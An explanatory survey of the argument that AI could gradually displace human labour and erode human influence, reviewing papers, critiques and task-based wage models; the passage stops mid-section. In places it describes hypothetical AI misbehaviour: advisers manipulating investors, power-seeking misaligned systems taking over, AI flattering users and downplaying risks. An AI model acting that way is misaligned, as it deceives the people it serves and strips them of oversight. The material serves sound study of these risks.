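# Economic Displacement and Loss of Human Influence as Risks from Advanced AI

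## What is being claimed, and the terms used

Economic displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) and the loss of human influence that may follow are a risk that economists, political theorists and AI safety researchers now study together. Economic displacement means that machines do work employers used to pay people for, so those people lose jobs, hours, pay or the chance to be hired. A translator is displaced in this sense if her agency starts sending her machine drafts to correct at half her old rate, even though she still has work. Firms, governments and cultures have always needed large numbers of people to keep them going, which has given ordinary people some influence over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this influence step by step, without a sudden AI takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, in culture and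 in the state. The paper's title is also the term for this process.

### The five links

The full claim is a chain:

1. AI becomes able to do most work more cheaply than people can.
2. Firms and states replace people with it.
3. People's share of income falls, and their bargaining power with it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people respond to them less.
5. The loss becomes permanent, and severe enough to count as a catastrophe.

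Any of these steps can happen without the next. A hospital may own software that reads scans better than its doctors and still keep the doctors because the law requires a doctor's signature. Firms may replace workers who then find equally well-paid jobs elsewhere. Wages may collapse in a country whose voters can still vote the government out. And a government may neglect its people for fifty years and then fall.

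Each link therefore needs its own evidence. Tests of what a model can do bear on link 1, payroll records bear on links 2 and 3, and the politics of oil states bears on link 4 by analogy. Nobody can observe permanence in advance, so the case for link 5 has to rest on argument and forecasts. AI executives who predict mass job losses are predicting the first two links and perhaps part of the third.

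Doubts about the links also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then about 17%. At 90% per link it is 59%, so modest disagreement about each link can lead to large disagreement about the final outcome. This calculation is too simple in one respect, because the links need not occur in order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers may stop investing in skills as soon as they expect automation, which would cause some of the damage before AI could do the work.

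### Terms about work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes OpenAI's own definition, a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" requires less than "essentially all", and the difference matters because people might still earn a living from the work AI cannot do. The first definition covers only cognitive work, so AI could meet it even if no robot could fix a roof.

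A task is a single piece of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) illustrates the difference with radiology. About ten years earlier, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. More than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, yet the country is short of radiologists. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, which also include checking the finding against the patient's history, deciding how urgent it is, telling the people who need to know and signing the report. An ageing population has also raised demand for scans, so the case shows that a job can remain after a central task is automated, but not that jobs generally will.

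AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it researchers already observe AI doing. An occupation with a high score may shrink or grow, depending partly on whether AI is a substitute, which replaces workers' effort, or a complement, which makes their effort more valuable. Drago and Laine contrast the laptop, which made office analysts more productive but could do nothing without them, with a future system that takes an instruction in plain English and does the analyst's work. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, use the economist John Hicks's older test of whether an invention makes employers want more or less labour at a given wage.

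The same tool can be both a complement and a substitute. If AI lets the best of a firm's ten analysts do the work of all ten, it complements her and substitutes for the other nine, unless demand for analysis grows tenfold.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* puts it at about 50% of output worldwide, or some $50 trillion a year. Pay can rise while the labour share falls. If an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while total wages rise from 60 to 80, workers are a third better off, but their share drops from 60% to 40%.

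### Terms about influence

People influence institutions in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, boycott, or buy from one firm because they disapprove of another. Implicit influence comes from institutions needing people's work, taxes, military service and compliance. A ruler who holds no elections still cannot starve the farmers who feed his army, even if they demand nothing, and he has to keep his soldiers content enough to obey him. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

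The two kinds depend on each other. A strike is explicit, but it works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could run the factory, production would continue after the workers walked out. A vote seems more secure, since it counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Much of the disagreement about link 4 is about whether rights like the vote would remain effective on their own, or whether they have always depended on governments needing the people who hold them.

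Relative disempowerment means that people stay as well off as before, or become richer, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. For example, if people start with all of an economy's income, and the economy grows twentyfold while their total income only doubles, they end up richer but with only a tenth of the income. The rest goes to AI-run firms that spend it on more computing. As a cultural example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions have in some ways flourished with modern tools while remaining marginal in the states around them.

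Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or affect what happens to them. In the economic version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford food and housing, even in a nominally very rich country. But people can also lose their influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a world to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Because absolute disempowerment doesn't require poverty, the boundary between it and relative disempowerment is blurred. People could probably still change an economy's course if they controlled a tenth of it, but probably not if they controlled a millionth. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of the threshold as an open research question.

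Three terms come from the study of oil states. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and taxes its people's work very little. The standard example is a monarchy that pays its officials out of oil exports. The resource curse is the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to weaken democracy, institutions or growth. Some careful studies find no political effect, and a few find a benefit. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is the claim that income from AI would weaken the incentive to invest in people, as oil income supposedly does in rentier states. For example, a government funded by data centres would have less to gain from paying for schools.

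An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, as would a worldwide tyranny that could never end, but a terrible war followed by recovery would not. For Link 5 to hold, the loss must therefore be both permanent and severe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for permanence, under which people must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. A loss of influence could meet this test even if people remained numerous and prosperous throughout.

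Severity is partly a moral question. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some versions might look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent AI systems. A reader satisfied with that could accept the first four links and the permanence but still reject the word "catastrophe".

### Four outcomes that people confuse

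Temporary unemployment is the mildest outcome that people describe as AI taking jobs. Jobs disappear faster than people can find new ones, but enough new jobs eventually appear. This can ruin lives without changing anyone's political standing.

Lasting loss of labour income, by contrast, means that wages fall and stay low because machines do most things at lower cost. Unemployment could still be low, since everyone might have a job that pays too little to live on. People could also avoid poverty if they owned enough shares or received enough public money to manage without wages. Hadshar adds that automation could raise the value of human work for a while, if the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck.

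Power could also become concentrated in a few people. Large projects have always needed many workers. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with the best AI systems could do without most of those workers, and so would not have to persuade them that the project was a good idea. This could happen without a slow decline in wages. A faction that controlled automated weapons could seize a government even during full employment, so refuting links 2 and 3 would not rule out that danger.

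In the last case, everyone loses power to AI systems, including owners and rulers. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has its legal authority but can no longer use it without harming the company. Hadshar sees no clean line between this case and rule by a few, and expects many scenarios to contain some of both. Even so, the two cases require different evidence. If a growing part of national income goes to the shareholders of a few technology companies, that is a sign of concentration, but it doesn't show whether those shareholders control what their companies' AI systems do.

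### Where the idea came from

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the first of these outcomes famous. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that a fifteen-hour week might satisfy people's need for something to do. He dreaded the idleness this could bring, but did not discuss who would own the machines.

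Keynes had supposed that everybody might face the problem of leisure. In a paper that became a book chapter in 2018, Korinek and Stiglitz thought it more likely that a few very rich people would face it while most workers fell behind. They modelled a machine that substitutes perfectly for human labour. In the long run, the gains in their model go to the owners of things in fixed supply, such as land. A government can tax such things without reducing their supply and use the money to compensate workers, so even a lasting loss of labour income had an economic remedy. The paper does not address whether any government would apply it, a question they described in a footnote as maybe even more difficult.

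*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose influence that have little to do with jobs. The first begins with machine learning being best at goals people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. As AI pursues such goals harder, the results move further from what people wanted. For example, investors own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect. People do get richer for a while, but their control over the levers of power fades, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper". In the second, more violent story, AI systems that seek influence for themselves come to dominate and then break with human institutions. Christiano explained in the comments below the essay that "influence" included control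 of the military, and that the slow phase could be quite short. Both stories assume that developers fail to make AI do what people intend.

Papers published in 2025 by Kulveit and colleagues and by Drago and Laine combined the economic and political strands. They asked what happens to politics once people's work is worth little, a question Korinek and Stiglitz had set aside. Kulveit and colleagues also dropped Christiano's assumption, arguing that people can gradually lose influence even while each AI system does what its operators ask.

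Since then the first link has become easier to test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements from the evaluation group METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The models did less well on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and found that none met its standard for employees.

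## The argument from lost work to lost influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud put *Gradual Disempowerment* online in January 2025. In July they presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view and need not report experiments. That version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), describes the possible loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". The argument consists of six claims:

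1. Large systems such as economies and governments respond to what people do, and they mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People's explicit and implicit influence keeps them on course.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
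5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument and thinks its proponents understate it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he objects that existing systems often serve people badly, and that dictators who needed their subjects' labour have still abused them. So an institution's need for people limits how badly it can treat them before production or obedience breaks down, but doesn't make the institution good. AI could remove that limit.

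### How the economy, culture and the state depend on people

People influence the economy partly through what they buy. They spend most of the money they earn by working, so firms do well by making what people want. If AI does the work, firms will sell to whoever still has money, which may be other firms, governments or a small number of owners. Managers would also hand over decisions about what to build and where to invest to AI, so people would lose influence as decision-makers as well as customers.

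Culture depends on people less obviously. Until recently an idea could spread only if people remembered it and passed it on, so customs that killed or disabled their followers tended to die out. Once AI systems write, recommend and imitate one another's work, an idea can spread even if it doesn't keep any human alive or productive. Tom Davidson, who rejects much of the paper, agrees with it on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). The paper also predicts that AI will compete with people as companions, which would let AI influence what people believe and value.

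States need people for money, force and administration. Governments tax people's work, so they gain when people are healthy and educated. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. They also need officials, who can delay a cruel order, leak it or make an exception. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, with automated security forces and AI caseworkers, would face none of these restraints. Legislators might keep their seats but rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and explain existing law.

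### Why firms and governments would hand work over

This can happen even if nobody intends to displace people. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to adopt AI, and competition is the most obvious. A law firm that lets AI draft its contracts can undercut one that doesn't, and a general whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones don't. AI is also easier to scale than human labor, which adds to the pressure. Training an engineer takes years, but a company can run another copy of a program as soon as it has the computers.

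Regulation also has gaps because legislators wrote most rules about work with human workers in mind. An employer may have to pay a minimum wage and payroll tax and give rest breaks when it hires a person, but not when it uses a program. The remaining pressure is that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If that leaves hospitals short of radiologists, they will need AI more.

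Each of these choices can make sense for the person who makes it. The authors add that people who resist the pressures will eventually lose their place to people who don't. How true this is depends on what it costs to keep people in charge. If human approval costs a bank 1% of its profits, the shareholders may tolerate it indefinitely, but if it costs half, they probably won't. Davidson complains that the paper is too abstract for a reader to judge how strong such incentives would be. When he tried to think of concrete cases, such as firms that stop producing food, he did not find the pressures convincing.

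### Why one system may not repair another

If wages collapse, voters could elect a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would restore incomes but leave people with less influence. A worker with a job has some hold over her employer and, through her taxes, over the state. After the reform, she relies more on the government for her income, while the government gets its revenue from AI companies and has less need of her. If it later halves the payment, she can't strike and has no wage to live on while she protests.

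Systems theorists call this "shifting the burden", in which a remedy relieves a symptom while the underlying weakness gets worse. Redistribution may also never begin. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and so win rules that let them automate further.

The same connections could also carry corrections. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) that such scenarios include feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process. Given how people have responded to earlier technologies, he considers it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect. Bank customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace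 them may organise long before it can. Jedlička calls a social upheaval set off by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

This is a good criticism of the view that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. Jedlička expects that events could branch, reverse or change abruptly, but he does not say the opposition would win, and the criticism does not show that it would. Workers and soldiers have more leverage while firms and armies still need them, so a movement that formed only after the damage was obvious might be too late.

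### From lost influence to catastrophe

The claim that losing most human influence would be an existential catastrophe needs a further argument. Kulveit and colleagues reason that the loss would be global and permanent, and that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish. Institutions that didn't need people would have little reason to reserve land and energy for them, which could lead to extinction or something comparable.

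Human influence would be lost globally only if competition reached every country, and any country that kept people in charge fell so far behind that it lost control of its own affairs. But many poor countries today govern themselves alongside much richer ones. Proponents of the argument would presumably reply that AI could make the gap far larger than any today.

It is harder to show that the loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and notes that a low value describes only the moment of assessment. Dependence alone doesn't establish permanence either, since a city's residents may still be able to replace the managers of an electricity supplier they depend on completely. For the loss to be permanent, people would have to be unable to regain influence by any means, including elections, revolt, relearning lost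 skills and switching the systems off. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that these would become harder, which is a weaker conclusion than that they would become impossible.

On the other hand, people could lose the ability to regain control before anyone noticed. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point at which people die from an earlier point at which they can no longer plausibly prevent it. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. These are one person's guesses from early 2025, but if the two events could be years apart, the absence of visible harm would not show that people could still regain control.

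People also disagree about how severe gradual disempowerment would be. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter called it a problem but not an existential threat by itself. He reasoned that humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire took over the earth, killed almost everyone who did not share his ideology and lived a very rich life. Another commenter found this disgusting and replied that such a future would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. Most people would probably agree with the second commenter.

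### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine begin *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025) by arguing that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those actors' hold on power. They use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and other large organisations with significant resources. Silicon Valley firms have offered free meals and laundry because they needed programmers who could easily leave. Governments pay for schools partly because educated workers earn more and pay more tax.

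AGI would remove the financial reason. Drago and Laine think it resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop, a few organisations would control it, and its income would not depend on most people's work. They expect the effect to be stronger than in oil states, which still need people to run their wells, ministries and armies, and whose rulers have some reason to diversify the economy because oil runs out. AI that could do all the work and kept improving would remove both that need for people and that reason to diversify.

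A common reply is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer a human teacher, but ask who would pay her. Parents without incomes could not, and a government that gained nothing from educated citizens would have less reason to. The economy could also run without ordinary customers, because companies and wealthy owners could trade land, energy and computing power with each other for their own projects, such as colonising Mars. A state could tax AI companies to pay its citizens an income, but it might then fall behind states that did not.

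This account differs from Kulveit and colleagues' on who loses control. Drago and Laine expect the executives, officials and owners who no longer need everyone else to remain at the top, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think these people could lose control too, and they give culture a larger part in the process. Spreading the ownership of AI widely might solve much of the problem if Drago and Laine are right, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, a country of shareholders could still lose control of the companies it owned.

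Both accounts emphasize the link between taxation and representation. Mowshowitz doubts that this link is crucial. He thinks ordinary people's influence depends more on what they can do when a government pushes them too far, such as rebelling or not being there to do the work. Drago and Laine themselves accept that strong democratic institutions can override the incentive to neglect people, as they believe happened in Norway.

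### How this differs from a takeover

The better-known fear is that AI systems will seize power, and Leonard Dung defends a version of it in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that competition will ensure somebody builds it. He also argues that some of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their designers didn't intend, because it is hard to give AI the intended goals. Disempowering people would help these systems achieve their own goals. Dung's argument depends on AI trying to take power, whereas in the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of Drago and Laine, people hand over power or stop sharing it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks.

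Even an argument for AI takeover can have a gap, as *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows by separating two meanings of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do her patients. But nobody can gain illegitimate power over another person without that person losing something. The usual argument that AI will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to, so it doesn't follow that people will have less power.

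Bales then distinguishes three ways people could lose:

- Domination means that AI holds illegitimate power over them.
- Incapacitation means that they can no longer build good lives, for instance because they lack food, shelter or friends.
- Disenfranchisement means that humans lose influence over the direction of civilisation.

People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of his examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say. Gradual disempowerment is mainly a theory of disenfranchisement, with incapacitation as its extreme form.

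Bales concludes that AI would radically disempower people only under strong assumptions. One is that some systems have goals with no limit in time or scale, such as making as much money as possible for ever, rather than advising on one share trade in the next minute. Another, needed for AI to dominate people, is that it is strong enough to control them but still has something to gain from their labour or lose from their resistance. Even then, trade might take fewer resources and be safer than force. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

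Bales's doubts matter less for the gradual case, because he sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together use up what people need. A million companies that each told their AI to increase profits would come close to this. But his warning about the two meanings of power still applies, since AI doing more of the work does not by itself show that people control less.

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, is open to the same objection. It argues that AI will become better than people at making decisions, that people will therefore leave most decisions to it, and that they will then lose control of the future. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that people already use software far superior to them at particular tasks, and it has not generally disempowered them. For example, a driver who lets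 a navigation program choose the route still chooses the destination. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that people would lose control over which goals are pursued, as well as over how to pursue them.

### Would AI advisers protect people?

Davidson thinks that aligned AI, which does what its users intend, would prevent the worst outcome. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries that host them. With truthful AI advisers more intelligent than any human, they would learn if they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Ordinary people could also have AI representatives, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recommends.

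Kulveit and his co-authors had also recommended such representatives, but he argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) that they would not be enough. States and corporations would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human and she may outwit them. In future, her cheap AI model might face the most capable model available, running on far more computing power. Corporate AIs could also share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal AIs would work for people who disagree with one another. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

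A reader of Kulveit's post suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate in a giant parliament. That might work, but the government would have to be willing to forbid companies and rich people from using anything stronger. Kulveit's research group had tried to study how AIs of unequal ability bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. So he describes his prediction that the weaker AI would lose as a bet.

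Competition may also keep people from following good advice. Some defenders of the argument imagine two rival teams. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. If the condition slows the second team down, the first team wins, and its humans may no longer control it. Davidson doubts that the condition would be much of a disadvantage, because an owner could let AI run her business unsupervised and still collect the profits. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people who give up day-to-day control can keep final control without falling far behind. The answer probably varies with the setting, since a shareholder can wait for an annual report but a military commander may have only seconds to make a decision.

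### Could votes and property replace work?

People might keep their influence without jobs. Davidson points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than half. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, similarly told Duvenaud in an interview that if humans own all the AI, they receive whatever it earns. Pensioners already live on savings and public money, and politicians do not ignore them.

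Mowshowitz replies that people would not own all the AI for long. He argues that someone with a goal will do better by giving an AI resources and setting it free, and that such systems would become economic agents without owners. He seems to confuse letting a system act on its own with giving up the right to its earnings. Davidson sees no competitive reason for owners to give up that right, though he allows that some might do so out of sympathy for their AI.

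A better reply is that property and votes need someone to enforce them. People already depend on the state for this, but a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, while a person whose labour is worth nothing may have no other income. Pensioners are a weak precedent because they live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect pensions of their own. Formal rights can also outlast the power that went with them. Britain's tax agency is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

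The history of the British monarchy is also evidence against a quiet decline, because Parliament executed one king and drove out another before later monarchs accepted a mostly ceremonial role. If AI-run institutions similarly had to fight for control, the process would look more like a takeover.

Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and he finds the argument from lost work to lost influence much more convincing for everyone else than for humanity as a whole. Property may therefore protect humanity as a whole but do little for most people. On culture, he argues that human customers would reward AI that helped them flourish and would copy the people it had helped. Kulveit thinks economic replies like this ignore where people's preferences come from. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it will help shape what they want to buy.

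### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but it did not convince him. Mowshowitz quotes his question: "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Nobody planned the industrial revolution or the spread of most religions. Cowen adds that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power when society unites against her, but that this rarely happens. He expects AI systems to check and balance one another as people do, and sees no reason to think they would collude against humans.

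Mowshowitz answers that the argument does not need collusion. Nobody has ever steered civilisation as a whole, but individual people had something to offer that others needed, and systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down or changed. Rivalry between human nations has done little to protect monkeys. Checks and balances among AI systems would likewise protect those systems from one another, but whether they also protected people would depend on whether any of the systems had a reason to do so.

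Cowen's question is still a useful corrective. If people have only ever had partial control over institutions, showing that AI has created a new problem requires evidence that their influence has fallen and that AI was the cause, not just an example of an institution that ignores them.

### Would something worse happen first?

AI capable of running an economy could also help someone seize a country, or seize one for itself. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. These systems would help solve it if they were reasonably trustworthy. If they were untrustworthy enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar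 one of power-seeking AI.

Mowshowitz agrees that other disasters could come first. He calls surviving them Phase 1 and keeping control afterwards Phase 2, and thinks gradual disempowerment happens by default to a civilisation that gets through Phase 1. The two writers therefore disagree more about whether aligned AI would solve the Phase 2 problem than about the order of events. Yet Mowshowitz's own best suggestion is to ask the aligned AI for a solution, provided nobody has already taken an irreversible step.

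Davidson would leave most of the work until later for a different reason. A coup may give no warning, but a gradual process gives people time to understand it and, if it threatens everyone, a very strong motive to stop it. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it is weaker if the early steps remove people's ability to respond, as with the citizen who comes to depend on a state that does not need her.

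Davidson also built the most convincing version of the argument he could. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt the leading companies' models for sale. Users prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who hand over more control get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI deserves to pursue its own aims or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. More cautious people keep some control by investing, but they are a shrinking minority. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. It requires AI to be somewhat misaligned, but not to seek power.

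### Is losing control bad?

Davidson objects to the assumption that people should keep making the decisions, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better and give them more of what they want. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. Others compare humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost its dominance as industry grew. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and millions of other people gained. If AI systems are conscious or have interests that matter morally, their gains might count too.

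The comparison with the aristocracy assumes that the law would keep protecting those who had lost power. Aristocrats kept their property under governments of other humans, who also found the same laws useful. People would need some comparable reason to expect institutions run by AI to protect them.

Bales considers a case in which AI systems matter morally and greatly outnumber humans. In such a society, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it does not follow that people should want to bring that society about while they still have the choice. Davidson's point does not settle whether gradual disempowerment is acceptable either, because he is defending a decision to hand over control to AI that people have good reason to trust. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody makes that decision, and people may find out whether their trust was justified only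 when they can no longer withdraw it.

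## What economic models predict for wages and ownership

Economists can use mathematical models to study the third link, in which people lose income because machines do their work. These models can't establish that AI will be able to do the work or that firms will adopt it, so economists assume some path for both and calculate the effects on output, wages and profits. Most of the models work in similar ways, but their wage predictions differ sharply. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much work machines can do.

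### Three effects of automation

Most of these models build on the task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a long list of tasks. People or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a recent version. It includes an identity that is true of any economy:

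average wage = output per worker × labour share

Automation makes some tasks cheaper, which raises output per worker (the productivity effect). It also moves the pay for those tasks from workers to the owners of machines, which lowers the labour share of income (the displacement effect). If the technology also creates new tasks that firms hire people to do, the labour share partly recovers, as it has in the past.

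The net effect on wages can be positive or negative. Suppose output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is 60, and automation raises output per worker to 110. The average wage rises to 62.7 if the labour share falls to 57%, but drops to 55 if the share falls to 50%. In the second case, new tasks would have to bring the share back to about 55% to return the average wage to 60.

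Wages are most at risk from machines that are only slightly cheaper than people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. If a shop replaces a cashier who costs $20 an hour with a machine that costs $19 an hour, it saves $1 an hour, but workers lose $20 in pay. A machine that costs $2 an hour would displace the same cashier but save $18, which somebody could spend on other things.

The result also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If investors supply as many machines as firms want at an unchanged rate of return, workers receive the whole productivity gain, even though their share of income falls. If machines are scarce, their owners can charge more for them. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, changing only the supply of machines from scarce to plentiful raises the average wage in 2030 from 9% below what it would be without AI to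 30% above it.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) follow the model to the point where machines can do every task. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do more complex tasks over time.

New tasks do not help workers in this model, because Korinek and Suh break work into very small mental operations and assume that these operations never change. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people could do long before AI.

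While human labour is scarce, output is

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is capital, L is human labour, A is general productivity and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume it is below 1, so a shortage of one task limits how much the others add to output. Machines do the tasks they can, and people do the others.

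The equation is simpler than it looks. If σ is 0.5 and both A and L are 1, output is 1 / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is output squared times (1−Φ)². With ten units of capital, this gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

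Wages rise at first because machines make everything else plentiful and people concentrate on what only they can do. Once machines can do about 70% of tasks, wages start to fall because too many people are competing for the remaining tasks. Wages collapse at about 91%, before machines can do every task, because some people have to go back to tasks that machines also do, where a person can earn only what an equivalent machine would earn. Output is then A(K + L), where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labor, and the wage is A.

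Wages can fall with little warning. In an example where Korinek and Suh make tasks harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence against a later collapse.

The table holds capital fixed, but firms would build more machines, which would make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their parameter values, wages keep growing as long as some tasks always remain for people and the fraction of such tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year.

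They also simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output grow at about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse, but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

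Korinek and Suh note that societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do them. When their model allows workers to differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while automation devalues the work of most others.

### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens long after AGI arrives. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that computing power grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, since computers can control machines, and even therapy. Restrepo suggests that people would give up the human touch for a tireless AI that knew them perfectly and matched the world's best therapists. Readers who think some people would always insist on a human will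 not accept the first assumption.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without expanding supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, design, judging court cases and academic economics.

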